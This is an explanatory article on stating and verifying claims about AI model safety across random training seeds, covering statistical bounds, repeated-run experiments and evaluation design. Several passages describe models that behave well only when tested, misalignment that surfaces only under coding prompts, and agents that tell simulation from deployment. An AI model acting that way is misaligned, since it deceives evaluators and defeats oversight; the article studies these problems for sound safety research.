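# Claims about AI model behaviour across random training seeds: how they are stated and verified

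## What a claim about training runs says

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights. A computer runs the network on a small batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage on general text, and post-training covers the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The training recipe is everything the developer fixes beforehand (data, architecture, objective, settings and code). A training run is one execution of the recipe from start to finish. It produces a checkpoint, the set of weights that people then test or deploy.

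Several steps of training use random numbers, so one recipe can yield many different checkpoints. A claim like "this training method gives a safe model" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that every checkpoint the recipe might yield is safe, that nearly all of them are, that they are safe on average, or only that the checkpoint the developer has is safe. Evidence for one of these readings may be very weak evidence for another.

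The ambiguity matters because runs of the same recipe often give models that behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good scores on held-out data of the same kind as its training data. They changed arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. Models with matching test scores performed differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover.

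### Where the randomness comes from

A computer usually draws its "random" numbers from a deterministic generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists five places where chance enters training:

- the initial weights, which the computer draws from a distribution such as a bell curve around zero
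- the order in which the shuffled training data arrive
- data augmentation, meaning random alterations of the training examples
- dropout and similar techniques, which apply random operations inside the network while it trains
- low-level arithmetic in software libraries that trade exact repeatability for speed

Variation in the arithmetic differs from the other sources because no seed controls it, and a developer can only switch it on or off. In one test, it changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003%.

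The random seed controls different parts of training in different projects, so "we varied the seed" can describe quite different experiments. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares language models whose pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, and whose post-training seed sets only the order of the examples.

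Small random differences between runs grow during training. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) varied the sources of randomness one at a time. Across 4,000 runs, varying only the initial weights gave test accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points, against 0.160 when every source varied. With shorter training, two runs that differed only slightly in one starting weight disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of their predictions. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) treated training as one map applied repeatedly, held every random factor fixed, and disturbed a copy of the network partway through. Changing one weight early in training reliably sent the copy to a different solution, while the same change made later had much less effect.

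Rounding errors on GPUs can make two training runs from the same seed produce different models. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that, with every seed fixed, repeated runs on CPUs produced identical models, whereas on GPUs the weights diverged within 100 steps.

Training randomness is easy to confuse with the randomness of a model's answers. A trained language model's weights are fixed, but its output still varies because the model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and the software picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the more likely fragments. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four fixed models 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and sampling seed. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the response changed at least once between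 refusal, partial answer and compliance. Repeating a request many times averages out this variation but not training randomness, because all the answers from one checkpoint are evidence about a single training run.

### Four claims about one recipe

The notation follows *Competing with sampling*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. A training algorithm T is a function that takes a seed s and returns weights, so T(s) is the model produced by a run with seed s. If hardware adds noise that the seed doesn't control, s must also represent that noise.

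The failure rate of that model, r(T(s)), is the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which it behaves unacceptably. If the model samples its answers, the sampling draw counts as part of the input. A run fails when its model's failure rate exceeds a stated limit ε. P stands for probability and E for the average, both over the randomness of training.

| Claim | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
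| All-runs | No run of the recipe fails | r(T(s)) ≤ ε for every s |
| Most-runs | At most a share δ of runs fail | P[r(T(s)) > ε] ≤ δ |
| Average | The failure rate, averaged over runs, is at most η | E[r(T(s))] ≤ η |
| Checkpoint | This one trained model has a failure rate of at most ε | r(T(s₀)) ≤ ε, where s₀ is the seed of the run in hand |

The share δ is a property of the training recipe. It is separate from α, which is part of the statistics of counting runs and is the chance that someone relying on a test or sample will draw the wrong conclusion.

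An all-runs claim implies the other kinds of claim. If no run exceeds ε, then the share of failing runs is zero, the average is at most ε, and whichever checkpoint the developer has is also within ε.

A most-runs claim gives a weaker bound on the average failure rate. In the worst case, a share δ of runs fails on every input and all other runs fail at rate ε, so the average is at most δ + (1 − δ)ε, which is less than δ + ε. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and δ is 1 in 100, the average may be as high as 1.01%, almost all of it from the runs that always fail. That is about a hundred times the limit that the other 99% of runs meet.

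Under a most-runs claim, a training run has at least a 1 − δ chance of producing an acceptable model. Once the run is finished, the claim doesn't establish whether that particular model is acceptable. A single good checkpoint supports an even weaker conclusion about the recipe. It shows only that the recipe can produce a good model, and every other seed might still produce a bad one.

### One average, several recipes

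Two different training recipes can each have an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. With the first, called the uniform recipe, every run produces a model that fails on 1 input in 10,000. With the second, called the lottery recipe, 1 run in 10,000 produces a model that fails on every input, and all other runs produce flawless models.

A single request to a single future model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure under either recipe. The recipes differ when one model answers a million requests. With the uniform recipe, almost every model fails about 100 times. With the lottery recipe, nearly every model has no failures, but one training run in 10,000 produces a model that fails all million requests. The expected number of failures is 100 in both cases, so the average does not distinguish the recipes.

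An average does limit how many runs can be bad, through a result called Markov's inequality. Let p be the share of runs whose failure rate exceeds ε. Each of those runs contributes more than ε to the average, and every other run contributes at least zero, because a failure rate is never negative. The average is therefore at least p × ε. It is also at most η, by assumption. Hence p × ε ≤ η, and

p = P[r(T(s)) > ε] ≤ η/ε.

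With η at 1 in 10,000 and ε at 1 in 1,000, at most 1 run in 10 can fail. The following recipes all have the same average of 1 in 10,000:

| Recipe | Share of runs with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Every run fails on 1 input in 10,000 | none |
| 1 run in 10,000 fails on every input, the others on none | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 run in 100 fails on 1 input in 100, the others on none | 1 in 100 |
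| 1 run in 11 fails on 11 inputs in 10,000, the others on none | 1 in 11 |

The last row comes close to the limit of 1 in 10, so nobody can improve the inequality without knowing more about how failure rates vary across runs. Using it to conclude that at most one run in a million exceeds a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 requires an average failure rate across runs of at most 1 in a billion. When ε is no larger than η, the bound is 1 or more and gives no information.

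An average must be even lower to support a claim about all runs. If the recipe draws uniformly from the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds and has no other randomness, a single bad seed raises the average by only ε divided by 4.3 billion, so the average would have to be smaller than that to rule one out.

Statisticians have found the lottery recipe's pattern in methods that people use. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, study procedures that output a range of values and guarantee that the range misses the true value at most, say, 10% of the time, on average over possible training sets. They point out that a procedure could meet this guarantee even if one training set in ten gave ranges that always miss. They prove that, without further assumptions, the guarantee does not rule out something very close to this for two well-known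 procedures, full conformal prediction and the jackknife+.

The proof uses a specially constructed learning algorithm, so it does not show that ordinary algorithms behave this badly. It also treats the training data as randomly drawn, whereas this discussion holds the data fixed and varies the seed, but the same logic applies.

Another procedure, split conformal prediction, sets aside part of the data for calibration and has a guarantee that applies to most training sets. Under a bound that Bian and Barber restate from earlier work, if 1,000 points are set aside and the nominal miss rate is 10%, the true miss rate is below about 13.9% for at least 95% of training sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) draws the same distinction between guarantees on average and guarantees "with high probability over training sets", which require a separate and stronger theorem.

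### "Typical" needs a distribution

When a most-runs claim holds with a small δ, the property is typical of the recipe. The term "typical" was used earlier in statistical physics. *Probability as typicality* (Volchan, 2006) calls a property typical when the size of the set of exceptions is at most some small tolerance. *Typicality First* (Wilhelm) requires the set of cases with the property to be nearly as large as the set of all cases. Both definitions need a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets, because "most" has no meaning without one.

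The obvious measure for training runs is the probability that the recipe's random draws produce each run. Another possible measure gives equal weight to every network that fits the training data, however rarely training reaches it. A kind of network that is rare under one measure may be common under the other.

*On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) holds that the choice of measure matters less, because a broad class of measures yields the same notion of "most". This is exactly true when the exceptions have measure zero, but it fails for the shares that matter in training. If 1 run in 10,000 fails under one distribution, a different distribution can put most of its weight on those runs. Anyone making a claim about typical runs therefore has to specify the distribution, and the claim applies to a given model only if that model was drawn from it. If a developer trains ten models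 and keeps the most capable, that selection changes the distribution.

Wilhelm also distinguishes typicality, which concerns the size of a set, from probability, which concerns how likely an event is. The two coincide for training runs if the developer draws the run at random from the stated distribution, so that the share of failing runs is also the chance that the next run fails.

Even a proof that failures are rare doesn't identify which training runs fail. Volchan gives a mathematical precedent. In 1909 Émile Borel proved that almost every real number is normal, meaning that in its decimal expansion every block of digits of a given length appears equally often in the long run. Yet nobody knows whether π or the square root of 2 is normal. Similarly, a developer with a theorem about most runs and one checkpoint can't tell from the theorem whether that checkpoint is an exception. Inspecting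 the seed won't help, because the number doesn't show how the trained model will behave.

### When each claim is needed

A checkpoint claim is enough, and other runs of the recipe are irrelevant, when only one finished model is used, that model stays unchanged, and the available tests can find the faults that matter.

Before training starts, there is no checkpoint to test, so the decision to go ahead must rest on a claim about the recipe. The form of that claim depends on the harm. If failures are minor and their harms add up, the right quantity is the average failure rate across runs, which equals the chance that a randomly drawn model fails on a randomly drawn input. If one bad model could do grave damage, the share of bad runs matters, and the average is useful only because it bounds that share through Markov's inequality. If nobody can say how the run will be chosen, the claim must cover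 all runs, because no other claim about the recipe holds however the run is chosen.

Test results for an old checkpoint do not transfer to a retrained one. The developers of *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a Turkish language model with 151 million parameters, trained a later version of their recipe with three seeds and counted 46, 30 and 59 failures on the same test. The three runs' helpfulness scores spread over six points, almost as far as those of the project's last fourteen checkpoints, whose recipes differed. Three runs are too few to estimate the share of runs that fail, but they show that the failure count from any one of them was a poor guide to the others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variance between its training runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually quote as their margin of error.

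Under the lottery recipe, the chance of producing at least one model that always fails also rises with the number of models trained, and reaches about 9.5% at 1,000 models.

Claims are harder to verify when tests cannot reveal every fault. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained first on insecure code, which made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After the second stage, it gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard evaluation. With a system prompt about coding, which resembled the earlier training data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard evaluation. A checkpoint claim could therefore be true of this model on the standard prompts but false on coding prompts, so the distribution over inputs needs to be stated just as much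 as the distribution over runs.

Knowledge of the training recipe can fill part of this gap. Suppose that 1 run in 100 has a hidden fault, that the tests catch the fault half the time, and that models without it always pass. A model that passes then has about a 0.5% chance of having the fault. If the tests never catch the fault, the chance stays at the 1% known from the recipe. That 1% must come from evidence other than these tests, because if they can't detect the fault, a hundred retrained models would all pass.

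## What counting good and bad runs can establish

The most direct evidence for a most-runs claim is a count of failing runs. A developer trains n models from one recipe, each with a different seed, tests each model, and records how many have a failure rate above the limit ε. The developer can then use that count to calculate an upper bound on δ, the share of failing runs.

### When every run passes

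We assume for now that the test always identifies a failing run. If each run fails independently with probability δ, all n runs pass with probability (1 − δ)^n. For a recipe whose runs fail half the time, three runs in a row all pass one time in eight.

To get a bound, reject every value of δ that would make n clean runs a rare event. With the error probability α set at 5%, that means rejecting every δ for which (1 − δ)^n is below 0.05. The largest value left satisfies (1 − δ)^n = 0.05, which gives

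δ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent runs, none failing | 95% upper bound on the share of failing runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Above about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation of the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs, so a bound ten times as tight requires ten times as many runs. No practical number of runs can prove a claim about all runs. After 2,995 clean runs, 0.1% of the 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds, or about 4.3 million, could still produce failing models.

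The 95% describes how often the method errs, not the probability that this particular recipe lies within the bound. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 recipes, each with a 30% failure rate. About 28 of them will pass all ten of their runs, even though their failure rate is above the 26% bound in the table. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the same warning about a similar certificate, which limits the chance of accepting a bad model but doesn't give the probability that an accepted model is good.

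The calculation also requires each run to be an independent draw from the whole recipe. Ten post-training runs that start from the same pretrained checkpoint share one draw of pretraining, so they count as one run of the full recipe, though they are still evidence about post-training from that checkpoint. The developer also has to count every run, which rules out retraining until a model passes.

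### When some runs fail

A single failing run refutes an all-runs claim. A most-runs claim may survive, with a looser bound. If k of n runs fail, the developer looks for the largest δ under which k or fewer failures would still happen at least 5% of the time. That value solves

Σ C(n, i) δ^i (1 − δ)^(n−i) = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs fail. Statisticians call the solution the Clopper–Pearson bound, or the exact binomial bound. With k = 0, only the term (1 − δ)^n remains and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

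| Runs | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |

These are one-sided bounds. Software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows 2.5% of error at each end. For ten clean runs, the upper end of that interval is about 31% instead of 26%.

The developer must fix the number of runs in advance. Bounding the failure rate at 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 runs with no failures or 473 runs with one. Suppose a developer plans 299 runs but extends the experiment to 473 if exactly one fails. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of accepting the recipe rises from about 5% to about 7.6%, because the recipe has two opportunities to pass.

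### Bad runs that the test misses

Real tests miss some bad models. Let d be the probability that the test catches a failing run. A run then registers as a failure with probability dδ, since the model must be bad and the test must also catch it. All n runs look clean with probability (1 − dδ)^n, and the bound becomes

δ ≤ (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d.

If the test catches only half of the failing runs, every bound in the first table doubles. The bound for fifty clean runs rises from 5.8% to 11.6%, and for fewer than five clean runs it exceeds 100%, which is uninformative.

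Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove a version of this result for a different kind of draw. They take one fixed model, draw requirements at random from a large population, and test the model on a few examples of each. One requirement for a self-driving car might be "come to a full stop at a stop sign." With 35 examples per requirement, the test detects a breach of at least 10 percentage points at least half the time. Under their theorem, the model must pass all of 600 drawn requirements to certify, with 5% error probability, that it breaches at most 1% of requirements by more than that margin. If the test never missed such a breach, about 300 requirements would be enough.

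The proof requires only independent draws, so it also works when the draws are training runs. A rough test on each of many runs can therefore support a strong bound, if failing models fail often enough for the test to detect.

Rare failures violate that condition. Suppose the limit ε is below 1 in a million and a run produces a model that fails on 1 input in a million. The model passes 10,000 random test inputs with probability (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or 99%, so d, the chance that the test catches it, is about 1%. If all failing runs were like this one, even 299 clean runs would leave the upper bound on the share of failing runs at 100%. The alternative is to test each model on more inputs, and catching this one with 95% probability takes about 3 million random inputs.

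A developer can estimate d by testing models with known faults. The forum post *calibrating alignment evals* borrows this idea from software engineering, where programmers insert bugs on purpose to see whether their tests find them. It proposes fine-tuning models to have specific faults, such as flattering the user or misbehaving only after a trigger, and measuring what fraction the evaluation catches. This estimate of d is itself uncertain. If a test catches ten planted faults out of ten, the 95% lower bound on d is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. With fifty clean runs, the upper bound on the share of failing runs is then 7.8%, and the chance that at least one of the two bounds is wrong is up to 10%. The estimate also holds only for faults as easy to find as the planted ones.

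If failing models recognise the test and behave well on purpose, d is zero and no number of runs gives a bound. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models testing before deployment as a game in which a tester places an agent in a simulation, possibly several times in a row, and deploys it only if it behaves well every time. In the game, the agent cannot tell simulation from reality, so it must choose the same way in both. Repeated testing then gives even a misaligned agent a reason to behave well most of the time, but an agent that can tell the two apart has no such reason outside the test.

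### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

An evaluation of a language model usually has three layers of randomness. The developer draws training runs, then prompts, then one or more sampled answers to each prompt. Suppose there are n runs, m fresh prompts for each run, and k answers to each prompt. The variance of the overall average failure rate is

σ²(run)/n + σ²(prompt)/(nm) + σ²(answer)/(nmk),

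where the three σ² terms measure how much results vary between runs, between prompts within a run, and between answers to one prompt. More answers shrink only the last term. More prompts shrink the last two. Only more runs shrink the first.

For example, a training recipe might have an average failure rate of 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs, when each model answers each prompt once.

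| Design | Answers in total | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 runs, 1,000 prompts each | 5,000 | 1.41 points |
| 5 runs, 100,000 prompts each | 500,000 | 1.34 points |
| 20 runs, 250 prompts each | 5,000 | 0.79 points |

Spreading the original 5,000 prompts over 20 runs instead of five nearly halves the error, while using a hundred times as many prompts with five runs barely reduces it. However many prompts are used, an estimate from five runs can't be more precise than one from 500 answers, each from a separately trained model.

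In the extreme case, the lottery recipe, a model fails on every input or on none, so one prompt shows which kind of model it is and further prompts add nothing. Under the uniform recipe, every model is equally bad, so prompting a model that has already been tested is as informative as prompting a new one. A developer can't tell which recipe is closer to the truth without training several models.

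Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that estimating a population average to within a margin e can require a number of draws proportional to 1/e², even when the exact score of every draw is known. Halving the margin can therefore take four times as many draws. Their draws are requirements for one model, but the same argument applies to training runs, so knowing three checkpoints perfectly would still leave the 63% bound in place.

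### Resampling seeds and test items together

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) gave researchers a set of repeated runs and a way to calculate the combined uncertainty. They pretrained BERT, a widely studied language model from Google, 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. Each run took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

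Their statistical method, the multi-bootstrap, extends the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data already in hand. The results form a table with one row for each pretraining seed and one column for each test item. The method has four steps:

1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25 available, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
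2. Draw a new set of test items in the same way.
3. Calculate the average score over the drawn seeds and items.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and use the spread of the averages as the estimate of error.

If a project also has several fine-tuning runs for each pretraining seed, the method first averages the results for each seed, because these runs aren't additional samples of pretraining.

Sellam and colleagues used the method to study gender bias in a system that works out which person a pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the correlation, across 60 occupations, between the system's association errors and the actual share of women and men in each job. Accuracy varied little across pretraining seeds (62.6 ± 1.2%), but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, so a researcher with a single checkpoint could have reported almost no bias or a great deal.

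They then tested a remedy, giving each of the 25 models some extra training on text with randomly swapped male and female pronouns. This lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26. Because each treated model had an untreated counterpart from the same seed, the researchers could resample the two as a pair, which removes much of the variation between seeds. The p-value, here the fraction of resamples in which the remedy appeared to raise the correlation, was 0.001.

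A second comparison showed the effect of leaving a source of randomness out of the analysis. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new models on the altered text from the start. The new models had an average correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the models that had received only extra training.

| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
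| Both | 0.132 |

The evidence that full retraining is better is weak once the analysis accounts for chance in both the training seeds and the selection of occupations. The advantage looks well established when only the seeds are counted as a source of chance, but that analysis treats the 60 occupations as the only ones that matter.

The multi-bootstrap estimates an average over seeds, so it supports claims about averages. It is unsuitable for estimating how often rare bad runs occur, because it can only resample existing runs. If all 25 models pass, every resample also passes, and the result shows no uncertainty about the share of failing runs, even though the zero-failure bound for 25 runs allows a failure rate of up to 11.3%.

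### When runs fall into two groups

Researchers often summarise repeated runs by a mean and a standard deviation. If the runs fall into two groups, this summary misleads the many readers who picture a bell curve, with most runs near the mean.

Suppose that nine runs in ten give a model that fails on 1% of inputs and one run in ten gives a model that fails on 81%. The mean failure rate is 9%, although no run is near it, and the standard deviation is 24 percentage points. A bell curve with this mean and standard deviation would put 35% of runs below a failure rate of zero, which is impossible. The true share of runs above a limit of 20% is 10%, and it is the same for a limit of 50%. The curve would put 32% of runs above the lower limit and 4% above the higher one, so it can overestimate or underestimate the share of bad runs, depending on the limit.

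A worse problem is that small samples can miss the bad group entirely. Three runs all land in the good group 73% of the time, and the report then reads "1% ± 0". The standard deviation is zero only because the sample contains no bad run, but a reader could take it as proof that the recipe is very stable. With three runs, the zero-failure bound on the rate of bad runs is 63%. Even ten runs miss the bad group 35% of the time.

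Publishing the failure rate of every run avoids the first problem, since readers can see the groups and count the runs above any limit they choose. Only more runs or some other knowledge of the recipe can remedy the second problem.

### Drawing whole environments

All the counts so far keep the training data fixed and vary the seed. Kalai (2025), in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, a short talk, proposed varying the training environment as well. Adam Kalai works on safety at OpenAI, and his starting point was that finished models are hard to evaluate, especially if they become more capable than the people testing them. He would evaluate the alignment process instead, meaning the code that trains a model and aligns it. The evaluation would run as follows:

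1. Build many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated actors.
2. Write a program for each environment that decides what counts as failure, for example an AI system taking control or a person using it to destroy everyone.
3. Run the whole process in each environment, pretraining included, to produce a new model there.
4. Let the simulation continue with that model in it, and record whether it ends in failure.

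Here a draw is an environment together with the training run in it. Let q be the probability that the process fails in a randomly drawn environment. (Kalai calls this epsilon, but it is not the limit ε used above.) The probability that n independent draws all pass is (1 − q)^n. The zero-failure bound therefore applies as before, and if 299 draws all pass, we can conclude with 95% confidence that q is at most 1%.

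What the bound covers depends on what the evaluator draws.

| What the evaluator draws | What stays fixed | What a clean sample bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | One checkpoint | The failure rate of that checkpoint |
| Requirements (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua) | One checkpoint | The share of requirements that it breaches |
| Seeds | The recipe, including its data | The share of failing runs |
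| Environments (Kalai) | The code of the alignment process | The share of environments in which the process fails |

Unlike ordinary testing, simulation lets evaluators follow a disaster for as long as they like, which they can't do in the real world. It can also expose a model that behaves well only during tests, because the simulated deployment comes after the simulated tests. This works only if nothing in the environment reveals that it is artificial, the same condition as in the game from *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*.

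The proposal is very expensive because each environment needs its own training data and its own full training run. Kalai acknowledged the expense and the need to make the proposal more efficient.

Little has been written about the proposal. Kalai said it was loosely based on a paper from 2021, when he was at Microsoft Research, but did not name the paper. Judging by the titles in dblp's list of his publications, *Adam Tauman Kalai*, the most likely candidate is "Learn to Expect the Unexpected: Probably Approximately Correct Domain Generalization", by Garg, Kalai, Ligett and Wu. Domain generalization means learning from several sources of data in a way that also works on a new source. In April 2025 Kalai said that no paper on the proposal itself existed. Slides from that December by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), for a tutorial Kalai helped to teach called *Human-AI Alignment*, list simulation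 among tools for overseeing future AI but don't describe the proposal.

Kalai himself raised the main objection. The guarantee covers future draws from the same distribution of environments, but the environment that matters is the real world. The evaluator therefore has to construct a distribution from which the real world could plausibly be drawn. He argued that a broad range of simulations is still safer than a single attempt to copy reality, because there is no guarantee if that copy is wrong.

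To quantify the objection, suppose the real environment is at most c times as likely as a simulated one to fall in any given set of environments. If the chance of failure in simulation is at most q, the chance in reality is at most c × q, which is 10% when q is 1% and c is 10. If the simulations leave out a feature that the real world might have, that feature has probability zero in simulation, so no finite c exists and the clean runs set no limit on the failures it might cause.

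Research on robots and self-driving cars suggests that breadth alone won't solve this. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) combines a bank of simulators with real-world observations to certify a system's performance. The method needs at least one simulator whose results have nearly the same mean and variance as the real ones. Checking that requires real data, which is available for a robot but not for the long-term effects of an AI system that nobody has built.

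*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) identifies another problem with simulators that a neural network learns from recordings. Engineers can measure a conventional simulator's error against real reference data, but a learned simulator generates futures that nobody has recorded, so there is nothing to compare them with. Its training data also mostly show what happened after ordinary actions, such as those of a human driver, and its predictions are least reliable when the system under test does something unusual. This problem would be acute for Kalai's environments if learned simulators supplied them, because the failures he wants to detect involve actions that no AI system has yet taken.

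## Experiments that retrain classifiers, agents and fine-tuned models

Much of the evidence about variation between training runs comes from small models and short fine-tuning runs of larger ones, because researchers have enough compute to repeat these many times. They change only the random seed, check that the models score about equally on the ordinary test, and then try them on inputs unlike the training data.

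D'Amour and colleagues explain why the last step should examine differences between the models as well as their average score. Sometimes the training data cause a fault. One system for diagnosing skin lesions relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. A model that fits such data as well as possible will use the ink, so retraining reproduces the fault. When the recipe is underspecified, meaning that several solutions fit the data equally well, retraining gives models with different faults, and perhaps some with none.

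D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test to look for such differences:

- comparing results across groups within ordinary test data, such as people with different skin types
- taking test data from another source, such as a different measuring instrument
- altering a single input in a controlled way and checking whether the output changes when it shouldn't

### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

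McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained copy of BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On held-out sentence pairs of the same kind as the training data, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. All 100 models were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on another 526.

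The researchers then tested the models on HANS, which exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%. The models varied widely on only one of HANS's six groups of examples, so someone who tested them on just the other five would have found the training recipe fairly consistent.

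A follow-up, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), sorts the 100 models into two groups. The "generalizing" models used sentence structure and did relatively well on the difficult examples. The "heuristic" models treated a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words and failed badly. Earlier work that the follow-up cites found nearly the same division in the models' weights, with the two groups in separate regions of low training error.

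Good runs can also be rare. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment in which Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 networks on an artificial task. Only a small number could combine what they had learned in new ways.

All 100 BERT models came from a single pretraining run, so their results concern fine-tuning from that one checkpoint.

### How much of the spread is test-set noise

Two models can get different scores without differing in quality. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some runs had produced better models, those that did well on one half should have done well on the other. The best quarter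 of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the single best run was no better than average there.

The models make mistakes on different images, and whether a model gets one image wrong is almost independent of whether it gets another wrong. For example, 36.2% of the models classified one difficult image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the models would be right on both images, but the actual share was 21.83%. A model that happens to be right on more of the difficult test images gets a higher test score but has no advantage on new images.

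This makes it possible to estimate how much runs differ in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on unlimited test data of the same kind. Let V be the variance of the test score between runs, n the number of test items, and vᵢ the variance between runs on item i alone. If a share p of runs get the item wrong, vᵢ is p(1 − p). The estimate subtracts the variance that independent mistakes would produce:

true variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × (V − Σ vᵢ/n²).

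Jordan applied this formula to several recipes:

| Training | Standard deviation of test score, in points | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes through the data | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For the long CIFAR-10 training, only about a twentieth of the variance reflects real differences between models, so retraining until the test score looks good would be useless. For short training and for BERT-large, whose fine-tuning is unstable, nearly all of the variance reflects real differences.

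The test score alone can hide a change in the training recipe's reliability. When Jordan doubled the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, the standard deviation of the CIFAR-10 test score rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated true variance rose fivefold.

Jordan found another exception when the test data differ from the training data. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, true accuracy on ordinary test images had a standard deviation of at most 0.07 points. The variance was at least six times as large on three sets of images from changed distributions. HANS is also a test on changed data, and its range of 0% to 66% is far too wide for noise to explain. Even on a test of only 100 questions, independent mistakes would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points.

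Jordan's result is strong evidence against large drops in ordinary accuracy but much weaker evidence against rare failures. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share (σ/d)² of runs can differ from the average by more than d, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 0.033 percentage points, at most about 1 run in 23,000 can be 5 points off. But up to 11% of runs could be 0.1 points off, which might mean failing on an extra 1 in 1,000 inputs.

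### A maze with an ambiguous goal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. In one experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent was given an image of a maze and was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. In test mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, it usually went to the gem. If the designers had wanted an agent that finds lines, this would be goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

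In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated whether such agents really prefer colour to shape. They noticed that the software shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends, and lines and gems in matching pure colours. Each training run took about 40 GPU minutes instead of 40 GPU hours, and they trained over 1,000 agents.

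The first 100 learned to reach a yellow line. Only the seed differed between them, although here it determined the training mazes as well as the initial weights. Each agent then faced the same 1,000 new mazes, with two objects in each. The researchers measured two things:

- **Preference** is the share of mazes in which the agent reaches a given object first. A trained agent steps on an irrelevant object by accident about 20% of the time, so 80% counts as a full preference.
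- **Capability** is measured by the average number of steps to reach an object, which is about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random.

A changed preference is worrying when the agent remains capable. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem and several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most remained capable, so the same training recipe had produced agents that were equally good at the training task but pursued different objects outside it.

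The likely explanation is that computers store images as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid and earns the same reward either way. An agent that relies on the red grid can see a yellow gem but not a green line, while one that relies on the green grid can see both and appears to choose the line.

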